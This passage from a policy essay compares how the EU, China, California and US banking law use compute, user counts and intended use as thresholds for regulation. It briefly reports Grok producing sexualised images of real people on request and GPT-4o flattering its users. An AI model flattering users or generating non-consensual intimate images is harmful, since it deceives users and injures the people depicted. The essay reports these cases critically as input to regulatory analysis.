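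Outside researchers may gain the most. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks and OpenAI's measures against them. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Similar access to ChatGPT data might let researchers check OpenAI's figures on users in distress.

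### Why a chatbot had to count as a search engine

The strictest tier covers only online platforms and search engines. An online platform stores what its users post and shows it to the public, as a social network does. ChatGPT generates its answers with a model and usually shows them to one person, so it fits that category poorly.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT did not meet this definition when it answered only from its training. Now that it can also search the web, the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

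*Searching for Answers* had argued for this reading six months earlier, because how the law treats a service should depend on what the service does for its users. The obvious objection is that a search engine directs people to other people's pages, while a chatbot writes its own text. No court had settled the question when the article appeared. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, so OpenAI could do the same.

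The Commission's reading seems right for the search feature, because the definition doesn't require a list of links. But many of the harms from wide use have little to do with searching. For example, someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan for suicide may get an answer that involves no web search.

It is unclear whether the new duties cover a conversation between ChatGPT and a suicidal user. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but also that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They see a case for treating plain chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. If that argument fails, the law will cover how ChatGPT chooses news sources better than how it responds to a suicidal user.

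A companion app with 60 million EU users and no web search would probably fall outside the strict tier unless it let users publish their characters or chats.

### The delay between crossing and compliance

OpenAI first reported more than 45 million users in October 2025, and its new duties start about 15 months later. The company had crossed the threshold some time before that report, so the full delay is longer.

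The six-month average was 41.3 million at the end of March 2025 and 120.4 million at the end of September. If it rose steadily, it gained about 13 million a month and passed 45 million in April 2025. The count for March alone was very likely above 45 million already, since the average lags behind the monthly count when a service is growing fast.

| Stage | Approximate length | Reason for the delay |
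|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to October 2025 | 6 months | OpenAI reports twice a year |
| October 2025 to 31 August 2026 | 10 months | The Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine |
| 31 August 2026 to January 2027 | 4 months | The law gives companies time to prepare |

The strictest duties will arrive about 20 months after the search feature crossed the threshold, when it will have more than four times the threshold number of users. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) quotes a written answer in which the responsible commissioner aimed to finish the assessment in the first quarter of 2026. But it was still going on in late April, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026).

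Most of this delay is avoidable. Classifying the next chatbot with web search shouldn't take ten months of argument, and monthly reporting would remove most of the first six months. With a month for reporting and another for the decision, the whole process would take about half a year. OpenAI was still subject to the DSA in the meantime, because the Commission and the company had treated ChatGPT's search as covered by the general duties for search engines since 2024.

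### Whether 45 million is too high

*Searching for Answers* cites two estimates of what the DSA costs a large platform: $150 million from the research arm of CCIA, a technology trade group, and €260 million a year from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. If the higher figure is right and the cost is mostly fixed, it comes to €5.78 a year per EU user at 45 million users and €1.40 at ChatGPT's latest EU user count. At one million users it would be €260 each, enough to put almost any consumer app out of business.

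So a high threshold makes sense for the full package of duties, but less sense for each duty on its own. A small service could write a short risk assessment or answer a researcher's request for far less than €260 million, and some of the estimated cost presumably comes from the size and complexity of the companies now paying it.

### Business users in the AI Act

The DSA counts the users of a service, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to models, and one model can run inside thousands of services. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model that the compute presumption does not cover.

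Two of the Annex's criteria concern reach. The first is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The second is the number of registered end users, for which it gives no figure.

A threshold of 10,000 business users is low for a leading model. OpenAI has more than two million business customers worldwide, so one of its models would reach the threshold if one in 200 of them were in the EU and used it. The count is also crude, because a bank with 100,000 employees counts the same as a freelance translator. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, uses the same figure but also requires 45 million monthly end users.

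Reaching 10,000 business users has much weaker consequences than crossing the compute threshold. It satisfies one criterion on a list, and the provider doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission must still conclude that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The words "or an impact" suggest that reach could be enough, but Hacker and colleagues read the Act's definition of systemic risk as still requiring advanced capabilities.

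The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model because of its reach. It would lack the data to do so, since nobody has to report how many people use each model.

### A plan for counting a model's users

Röttger and colleagues (2025) propose a way to collect data on how many people talk to a given model, because they are concerned about bias that adds up over many conversations.

The reports would come from whoever gives people access to the model. This could be its developer, a cloud company that hosts someone else's model, or an employer that runs one on its internal network. These hosts know which version they are running. The researchers considered surveying the public instead, but most people who use ChatGPT couldn't say which version of which model answered them.

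Each month, a host would report three figures for every general-purpose model it offers:

- registered users of its apps and websites
- internet (IP) addresses, for visitors without an account
- users of its API

All three would count only people who sent the model more than a minimum number of requests that month. Counting IP addresses is slightly less accurate than counting accounts, because one person may use several addresses.

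The plan has two cut-offs:

| Cut-off | What it counts | Plausible level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Users of all general-purpose models at one host | Thousands | The host has to report every month |
| Trigger threshold | Users of one model across all hosts | Millions | Reach becomes a factor in judging the model's systemic risk |

Suppose the threshold is two million users, and three hosts offer the same model to 900,000, 700,000 and 500,000 people. No host reaches the threshold alone, but together they have 2.1 million users, so the model crosses it. The model's developer might not be one of the hosts.

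Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting threshold to apply to hundreds of hosts. They prefer it to one based on revenue or staff numbers because a small company can serve many people. Because nobody yet knows how users are distributed across models, they suggest starting the reports several months before setting either threshold. The authority could then set the reporting threshold to cover, say, 90% of all use.

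### The undercount through APIs

The host of an API counts each app as one user, so the plan has the app's operator file a report too. For an app with a million customers, the authority would count those million plus the one API user, which hardly changes the total. It would also count people more than once if they use the same model through several hosts, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to have little effect.

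The correction works only for apps large enough to report. With a reporting threshold of 5,000 users, a model could serve eight million people through 2,000 apps with 4,000 customers each, but its API host would report 2,000 users and the apps would report nothing. A regulator could fix this by also asking API hosts for the number of requests. A model with few reported users and a very large number of requests would then merit a closer look, though some of that traffic would come from agents running overnight for one customer.

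A threshold applied to each model can also miss a service that splits its users among model versions. A chatbot with 12 million users might send four million to each of three models. None of the three would reach a threshold of five million, even if they shared the same training data and political slant. The DSA avoids this problem by counting users of the whole service. For shared biases, it would be better to count the users of closely related models together.

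### Doubts about using reach in the AI Act

Röttger and colleagues stop short of recommending that the EU adopt a reach criterion. Such a criterion would cover widely used models with unremarkable abilities, so more companies would have duties and the regulator might give less attention to the most dangerous models. Rules about bias, unlike rules about weapons, are also politically contentious. The regulator would need experts on both bias and weapons.

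They also leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports from hosts. If it doesn't, the plan needs new legislation.

The resulting duties would also only partly fit the risk. The four main dangers in the EU's Code of Practice come from advanced capabilities, and protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing to reduce gender stereotypes in the stories it writes. Other duties are general enough to help. For example, a provider has to document its risk assessment and could include tests for bias. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the Code is compatible with regulating reach, which seems fair, but a rule written for widely used models would presumably require regular tests of their answers on disputed subjects and include few requirements about theft.

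### China's rules for human-like AI

China's threshold is hundreds of times lower. Five government departments jointly issued the measures that set it, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction (final text, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The law firm Han Kun (2026) gives AI companions, virtual partners and AI counselling as typical examples.

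Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and teaching software are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Whether the rule applies therefore depends first on how a system is used, and then on how many users it has.

A provider has to carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator in any of these situations:

- it launches the service or adds human-like features
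- new technology changes the service substantially
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- a risk to national security or the public interest exists
- the authorities prescribe or request an assessment

A start-up can't avoid the first assessment by staying small. A provider must complete another when it reaches the user threshold, which seems useful because at launch it can describe its plans but has no results. Each assessment has to cover how many users the provider has, how long they use the service, how old they are, what they complain about and how the provider handles people in extreme distress.

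Services below the user thresholds could still have users at risk of suicide. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service just below China's monthly threshold would have up to 150 such users a week, and one just below the EU's would have up to 67,500. The numbers could be higher for companion apps, which may attract more lonely or troubled people than ChatGPT does.

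The cost per user depends heavily on when the assessment takes place. A $50,000 assessment would cost 50 cents per monthly user for a service with 100,000 users, but $100 per user for a start-up that launches with 500. The assessment at launch does, however, check the service before anyone gets hurt. A short assessment at launch and a full one at the user threshold would be cheaper, although the text calls for the same contents at both points.

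Most of the protections apply to services of any size. Companion services may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and notify a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is clearly in danger. But staffing and technical measures for managing content must suit the size of the service. This makes sense for work such as human review, because its cost rises with the number of users.

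The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), which is tiny compared with the DSA's, and it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. The authorities can also stop new registrations or shut the service down. App stores must check the assessment and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. For a small company, removal from the app stores is a much greater threat than the fine.

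Counting users accurately reduces their privacy. Providers must have users register and give their age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact. Registration gives a more reliable count than IP addresses and helps in a crisis, but it also ties intimate conversations to identifiable people. The measures also ban content that the state considers subversive, so the authorities could use the same records to police political speech.

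### What a user count misses

China and the EU both count users, while the expected-harm formula depends on the number of uses. Suppose 50 million people each ask a recipe assistant five questions a month, and 200,000 people each send a companion app 100 messages a day. The recipe assistant receives 250 million messages a month and the companion app about 600 million. A DSA-style threshold would cover only the recipe assistant, although the companion app has more than twice as many chances to fail and its failures are likely to be worse.

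China reduces this problem by limiting its rules to emotional services before it applies a user threshold. But this narrow scope leaves out people who become attached to a general assistant. Some users told ChatGPT about suicidal plans, although OpenAI didn't build it as a companion. A provider in China could argue that a similar product is a work assistant and therefore exempt. The exemption depends on whether users have continuing emotional interaction with the product, so a regulator who looked at actual conversations could reject that argument.

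User counts also miss copies that people run on their own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without a host, an account or a monthly report. Röttger and colleagues leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves. They don't expect such use to come anywhere near the millions of users that matter for reach, and they consider it impractical to require individuals to report.

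Counting only the people who use a model through hosts seems reasonable for harms such as bias. If ten million people use a biased model through hosts and 50,000 more run it at home, the count is too low by about half a percent. The omission is far more serious for weapons or cyberattacks, where one private copy may be enough, but a user threshold is the wrong test for those risks anyway.

Modified copies of a model are harder to count. If 200 companies each adapt the same open-weight model and serve 50,000 people, ten million people use some version of it. The model crosses a threshold of one million users only if the regulator treats the 200 versions as one model. Adding up their users would be sensible if all the versions inherited the same bias, but if one company introduced a fault, it would make more sense to act against that company.

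Even a perfect count of an open-weight model's users doesn't settle who should act on it. The developer may never have served any of those users, and it can't change the copies on other companies' servers. It could publish test results and a corrected version, but only the companies hosting the model could install the correction or watch for users in distress. Duties that concern live conversations therefore belong with the hosts.

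Companies can also stay below a user threshold by dividing a service. Ten companion apps with 90,000 monthly users each would all be below China's monthly threshold, despite having 900,000 users in total. Each app would still need an assessment at launch, which is a good reason to combine a user threshold with a duty that applies from the first day.

### Grok's images on X

A new feature in an existing service can have an enormous audience as soon as it launches. A user-based law can apply to the feature immediately if the service has already passed the user threshold. The European Commission designated X, then called Twitter, as a very large online platform in April 2023, so the strictest duties already applied to X when its built-in chatbot, Grok, began to produce sexualised pictures of real people on request.

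In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear and doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones, so the number of victims can't be worked out from it.

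| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | X announces that it will stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings |

The DSA requires a designated platform to assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. An ordinary platform with a few million users has no such duty. Because X was designated, the Commission could ask whether it had assessed Grok and demand internal documents. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

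All of this happened after the images had spread. X had changed Grok twice by the time the proceedings opened. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot around 10 January, and Britain's media regulator had opened its own investigation, so the changes can't be attributed to the DSA alone.

A final decision will take much longer. According to Verfassungsblog, DSA investigations typically last 18 to 24 months, which would put the outcome for Grok between July 2027 and January 2028. In December 2025, weeks before the images appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for other failings, in a case that took about two years.

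The threshold worked well here, since it had brought X under the strict rules more than two years before Grok's image editing launched. But nobody outside the company had to see a risk assessment before the feature went live. A regulator could require the largest services to file one a few weeks before launching such a feature, and delay the launch if they fail to do so. That would slow down some harmless features, but Grok's image editing was obviously open to abuse and had no urgent purpose.

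The designation also covered only X, which left Grok's separate app and website outside the strict tier. ChatGPT later became the first AI chatbot to enter that tier.

The number of users is a poor guide to the number of victims of this kind of abuse, because the people in the photographs did not make the requests to Grok and some may never have used X. An undressing app with 10,000 users can humiliate each victim as badly as Grok can. The EU has banned such apps, regardless of size, since 2 December 2026.

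## Rules based on use, and how the tests compare on the same systems

The EU could ban undressing apps outright, but many other uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or emergency patients, can help people as well as hurt them. The EU's AI Act allows these uses but attaches duties that depend on what the system is for. In the expected-harm formula, a user threshold tracks the number of uses, while a use-based rule tracks the chance of failure and the harm per failure.

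### The EU's list of high-risk uses

A system can become high-risk under the Act through the product it belongs to or through its purpose. The product route applies when EU law already requires an outside body to certify a product, such as a lift or many medical devices, and the AI is that product or helps keep it safe. The purpose route covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Essential services include emergency patient triage and credit scoring.

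The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, let people oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure. A hospital that buys a triage tool has to keep its logs and assign trained staff to supervise it.

The classification depends on the *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider may decide that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but must document that judgement and register the system.

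Suppose a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency assesses 50,000 patients a year in one hospital, or 50 million a year across a thousand hospitals. If it dangerously underrates one patient in 10,000, that is five people a year in the single hospital and 5,000 across the thousand. Rules based on use impose the same duties in both cases, because each patient faces the same risk and can't choose another tool.

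A cost-benefit test can support the same result. If compliance costs €200,000 a year and society values avoiding one serious harm at €1 million, the duties are worth their cost in the single hospital if they prevent one harm every five years. The tool would harm 25 people in that time, so the duties need to prevent only 4% of those harms.

A user threshold would work badly here because the tool's users are nurses and doctors. If a thousand hospitals have 40 users each, the tool has 40,000 users, which is below even China's threshold for companion apps, but 50 million patients depend on the results.

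Company size does affect the paperwork. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment to the AI Act, lets small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger ones, submit simplified technical documentation. A firm's quality management may also be proportionate to its size, but it must still provide the required level of protection. This seems sensible because it cuts a fixed cost without giving a small hospital's patients a worse tool.

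### How Article 7 brings scale back in

How widely a kind of AI is used matters when the Commission changes the list. The Commission can add a use that belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it must weigh 11 criteria when judging that risk. These include how far a system "has been used or is likely to be used" and the potential extent of the harm, in particular its intensity and "its ability to affect multiple persons".

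Neither criterion contains a number, and the second doesn't require counting victims. The Commission must also consider whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position, whether the harm is easy to reverse, and how large the benefits are. So a rarely used system could still justify a new entry if its mistakes were serious enough.

Wide use can put a whole category on the list, and the duties then apply to even the smallest product in it. The Commission can't use Article 7 to single out one very popular product.

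The Commission also couldn't easily use its power to add uses to Annex III to cover companion apps, however popular they become, because companionship isn't one of the eight areas. Annex III already covers an app that infers emotions from a user's voice, because it lists emotion recognition from biometric data, but it doesn't cover a text-only app with the same users and the same effect on them.

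The criteria also include past harm or serious concerns documented in reports. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that waiting for evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure. Article 7 partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission consider likely future use. But a new use with few users will have produced few reports, so the Commission will probably add a use to the list only after it has spread.

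### The postponed dates

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need outside certification | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to meet general requirements such as accuracy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Many national authorities were late too.

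The delay will matter beyond the new deadline because the duties will mostly not apply to systems already on sale by then. A company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model after it without new obligations, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A triage tool introduced in one private hospital in November 2027 could spread to a thousand by 2030 without ever having to comply, while an identical tool launched a month later would have to comply in full from its first patient.

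Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which should cover many public hospitals. For other systems, the exemption gives providers a reason to keep an old design even if a better one would make fewer mistakes. The exemption could instead end when a system's use grows. If a tool had spread from one hospital to 50, its provider would have the money to comply, and far more patients would benefit from its compliance.

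### The ban on nudification apps

The ban on undressing apps applies regardless of size and does not exempt older systems. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may offer or use AI in the EU to create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The same amendment bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if people can predictably and repeatedly get such images from a general image generator, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second condition would apply to failures like Grok's. Under it, some providers may also need stronger safeguards than others, because what counts as reasonable depends on the system. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can watch for misuse,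 while one that has published its weights can do much less.

No threshold is necessary because an undressing app has almost no legitimate benefit to lose, so shutting down a small one costs society nothing.

The main difficulty with rules based on use is enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes an analysis that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Nine of the ten leading sites were still accessible on the afternoon the ban began. The sites had together received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. One afternoon is too short to test a new law, but it shows that most of the sites had not closed in anticipation.

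Even if every EU visit had come from a different person, the sites together would have had about a seventh of the 45 million users that trigger the DSA's strictest duties. The Commission has therefore turned to companies above that threshold. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading. These companies can cut off much of an app's audience even if its operator is anonymous or outside Europe. A rule that applies to services of every size still seems to need large intermediaries to enforce it.

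Fines do depend on company size. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A site with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €70,000, so an order to shut down would probably deter its operator more.

### A model with no single use

The main weakness of a use-based rule is that a general-purpose model has no single use. The same chatbot can suggest a recipe, rank job applicants and tell a nurse which patient to see first. An accuracy test also has to be tied to a specific task. A hospital can measure how often a triage tool misjudges urgency, but nobody can give one accuracy figure for everything ChatGPT does.

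Under the draft guidelines that the Commission published for consultation in May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of purposes and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. On this strict reading, ChatGPT would be high-risk by default. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether this reading is correct.

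Providers would have a strong incentive to rule out every Annex III use in all their materials. Some customers would presumably ignore this. If one of them set up the chatbot to screen job applicants, it would have changed the system's purpose and would take on the provider's duties, even though it can't inspect the model. If the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would have few duties and would not have to hand over documentation or help with testing.

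Classifying every general chatbot as high-risk would require providers to prepare for hiring, lending, exam marking and triage all at once, even for customers who only want recipes. A better rule might require the model's provider to give standard test results and known weaknesses to any business that uses the model for a listed purpose, regardless of the provider's terms of service. The business would still have to test the model on its own applicants or patients.

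The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are meant to close the gap, but they start from training compute. Hacker and colleagues note that this arrangement is commonly criticized because many harms arise in particular applications, not in the model. A product that combines a small model with an unlisted use can fall outside both sets of rules.

### Five systems under every rule

Five systems show where the rules differ:

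- A companion app has two million monthly users and runs on a small model that took 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The main danger is to users in distress.
- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. It poses the same danger to users in distress, along with faults and biases that reach many people at once.
- A company with $5 billion in annual revenue uses a frontier model only internally. The model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and could attack other companies' computers.
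- A triage tool in one hospital could misjudge emergency patients.
- A firm with $5 million in revenue plans to publish the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Anyone could then misuse it.

In the table below, "catches" means the rule imposes duties suited to the main danger in time to help. "Partly" means it applies but mostly addresses something else. The table assumes each public product is available wherever the rule applies.

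| Rule | Companion app | ChatGPT | In-house frontier model | Triage tool | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold (10^25 FLOP) | Misses | Partly | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| 10^26 FLOP plus company size (three US states, FRONTIER Act bill) | Misses | Partly | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| DSA (45 million EU users) | Misses | Late | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Rules for companion services (China, California) | Catches | Unclear | Misses | Misses | Misses |
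| Count of each model's users (proposal, with a threshold of one million) | Partly | Partly | Misses | Misses | Late |
| Capability tests for weapons and cyberattacks | Misses | Partly | Late | Misses | Catches |
| EU list of high-risk uses | Misses | Late | Misses | Late | Misses |

No rule clearly catches more than one of the five cases. These cases are deliberately awkward, so the table makes the rules look worse than a random sample of products would. It still shows that no single measure covers all the dangers.

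Training the in-house model took 20 times the compute in the EU's threshold, but the model still escapes the EU's duties because they apply to general-purpose models that a company places on the market and generally leave out models used purely for internal work. If the company later decided to sell access, the duties would begin only after months of internal use. California's law also covers a large developer's internal use, and requires regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could cover the company too.

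The open-weight model gets the opposite result because it falls between the European and American compute thresholds. At the prices used earlier, training it would cost about $48 million, well within reach of a firm with investors and almost no sales. The EU's duties and capability tests are useful here mainly before release, when the firm can still test the model and decide not to publish it. A count of users would come too late, since the weights would already be public.

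ChatGPT is the only system that no rule leaves out entirely, but none fits it well. The compute and capability rules deal mostly with catastrophic risks. The DSA's strictest duties come closest to addressing the harms from wide use, but they take effect about 20 months after ChatGPT search crossed the user threshold and may not cover every conversation. If the draft interpretation is kept, the high-risk list will matter from December 2027, mainly for uses such as hiring.

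Five of the seven rules don't cover the companion app. Its model is too small for the compute thresholds, its audience is far below 45 million, and companionship isn't a listed use. China's rules apply because they cover emotional services and set a low user threshold. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots of any size and requires them to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Whether either law covers ChatGPT depends on how a regulator or court views its conversations.

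Some lighter EU rules do apply to the companion app. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The notice costs almost nothing at any size, but it does little for someone who already knows the chatbot is AI and has become attached to it anyway.

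Only the high-risk list covers the triage tool. The table marks this coverage as late because the duties begin in December 2027. They may never apply if the hospital is private and buys the tool before then.

### Ways to combine the tests

A law can require a system to meet two conditions, or let either one be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 15 of the dangerous systems and a user threshold covers 12. Each also covers 10% of the 980 harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the combinations work out like this:

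| Rule | Dangerous systems covered | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 15 | 98 |
| Users only | 12 | 98 |
| Both conditions | 9 | 10 |
| Either condition | 18 | 186 |
| Either condition, then a review | 16 | 19 |

Regulating only systems that meet both conditions spares nearly all the harmless ones but misses more than half of the dangerous ones. Regulating any system that meets at least one condition misses only two dangerous systems but burdens 186 harmless ones.

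In the last row, the cheap measures determine which systems get a costlier review that correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous systems and clears 90% of the harmless ones. If a review costs €50,000 and the full duties cost €1 million, reviewing 204 systems costs about €10 million, and full duties for the 19 harmless systems that fail the review cost another €19 million. Imposing full duties on everything that meets either condition would waste €186 million on harmless systems. Reviewing first saves more than €150 million but misses two more dangerous systems.

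Reviews also produce evidence, which full exemption would not. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument that regulation should first help governments identify and study risks. Regulators could require a developer to submit test results long before anyone knows whether its model needs restrictions.

The right combination of conditions depends on how the harm comes about. Requiring two conditions makes sense if the harm needs both. Slight political bias, for example, does little damage unless the model has many users and answers political questions. For cyberattacks, a capable model is enough, and adding a minimum number of users would exempt the in-house model that worries regulators. A company-size condition usually reflects who can pay, so it belongs only with expensive duties such as audits.

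Of the five systems in the table, a rule requiring both 10^25 FLOP and 45 million EU users would cover only ChatGPT. A rule requiring either one would also cover the open-weight model. To cover all five, a rule would have to include any system that falls under at least one of four tests: the EU's compute threshold, the American rules on large developers, the rules for companion services, or the list of high-risk uses. A company operating in all these places already faces roughly that combination, although no single government has all four.

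Expected harm also depends on the risk of each use, so a different user threshold for each kind of use would be better. The threshold would be very high for recipe assistants and perhaps 100,000 for companion apps. Triage systems would have no threshold, so the rules would apply to them however few users they had.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the asset threshold

American banking offers a rare chance to see what happened after legislators moved a threshold. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, stricter federal rules began at $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion where it saw a need. In 2019 the Fed used that power sparingly, setting fairly light requirements for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

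Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and were about to withdraw some $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank the next day.

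Vice Chair Michael Barr led the Fed's own review, which came out that April. It estimated that the bank would have fallen short of the older requirements for easily sold assets by about 9% in December 2022 and about 17% in February 2023, so the gap would have been visible before the run. The review concluded that tougher rules might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

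The threshold was only part of the problem. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had been slow to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Defenders of the 2018 law can fairly point out that the Fed already had the legal power to demand more.

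However, that defence weakens the case for relying on discretion, because the Fed mostly left its discretion unused. AI regulators often have a similar power, such as the Commission's right to designate a model below the compute threshold. If a danger is serious and easy to foresee, a low automatic threshold that lets regulators exempt harmless cases seems safer than a high one that lets them add dangerous cases.

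Transition periods caused another gap. Silicon Valley Bank had passed $100 billion in assets by early 2021 but would not have faced its first Fed stress test, a simulation of how a bank would cope with a crisis, until 2024. ChatGPT's long wait for the DSA's strictest duties is a milder version of the same problem. Rules for fast-growing companies should account for their expected size in a year, for instance by starting the preparation period when they reach half the threshold.

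An earlier stress test might not have helped much, because the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates and the bank was hurt by rising ones. A regulator can scrutinize the right institution and still run the wrong test. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it checked whether users liked GPT-4o but not whether the model flattered them.

### Staying just below the line

Banks also adjusted their size to the rules. New York Community Bancorp kept its average assets just under $50 billion for several years while that threshold applied, and told investors it was doing so. After Congress raised the threshold, the bank grew, and in March 2023 its assets passed $100 billion when it bought much of a failed bank. Less than a year later it cut its dividend by about 70%, partly to build capital for the stricter rules above $100 billion.

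An AI developer could do the same with little delay. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP uses 1% less compute than the American threshold. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, the developer can make up that 1% by waiting about four days. A developer that wanted the equivalent of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to wait about 13 months, but its model would still be exempt.

A regulator can learn something about costs from such behaviour. If a service stays at 44 million users when it could have 50 million, and each user brings in €10 a year, it gives up €60 million a year and must expect the duties above the threshold to cost more than that. Many companies clustering just below a threshold would be a sign that the duties begin too abruptly or cost too much.

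Averaging a measure over several quarters, as bank regulators do, stops companies from avoiding a threshold by shrinking briefly on the day of the count. Counting related companies together makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a business in two. A company can still deliberately stay small, which can be harmless if the danger grows with size. But if the threshold is only a rough proxy for danger, a company can stay below it and remain just as dangerous.

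### How far the comparison goes

Silicon Valley Bank is only one case, and nobody can test whether it would have survived 2023 under the old threshold. Two other banks below $250 billion, Signature and First Republic, also failed that spring, but the three shared some weaknesses and customers' fear spread from one to the next, so their failures are not independent evidence.

Bank assets are also easier to measure than compute or users. Banks report them every quarter under common accounting rules, and a dollar of assets means roughly the same at every bank. The same amount of compute, however, produces a more capable model each year, and a count of monthly users can include both people who ask for recipes and people who confide suicidal thoughts.

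Hacker and colleagues point out that research on systemic risk in finance concentrates on how institutions affect one another, while the AI Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of individual models. One bank's collapse can start a run on another, but a faulty chatbot doesn't usually make its competitors faulty. Many products can still fail together if they run on the same model. The closest AI equivalent of a bank's assets may therefore be the number of businesses and institutions that depend on a model, which regulators hardly measure.

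Size is also a weaker guide to risk in AI than in banking. Exempting a bank with $1 billion in assets from the strictest rules is fairly safe because it can't bring down the financial system by itself, but a model with no customers can still break into another company's network.

Finally, authorities have ways to contain a bank failure. American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and guaranteed all its deposits by Sunday evening. A provider can sometimes withdraw a chatbot as quickly, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.
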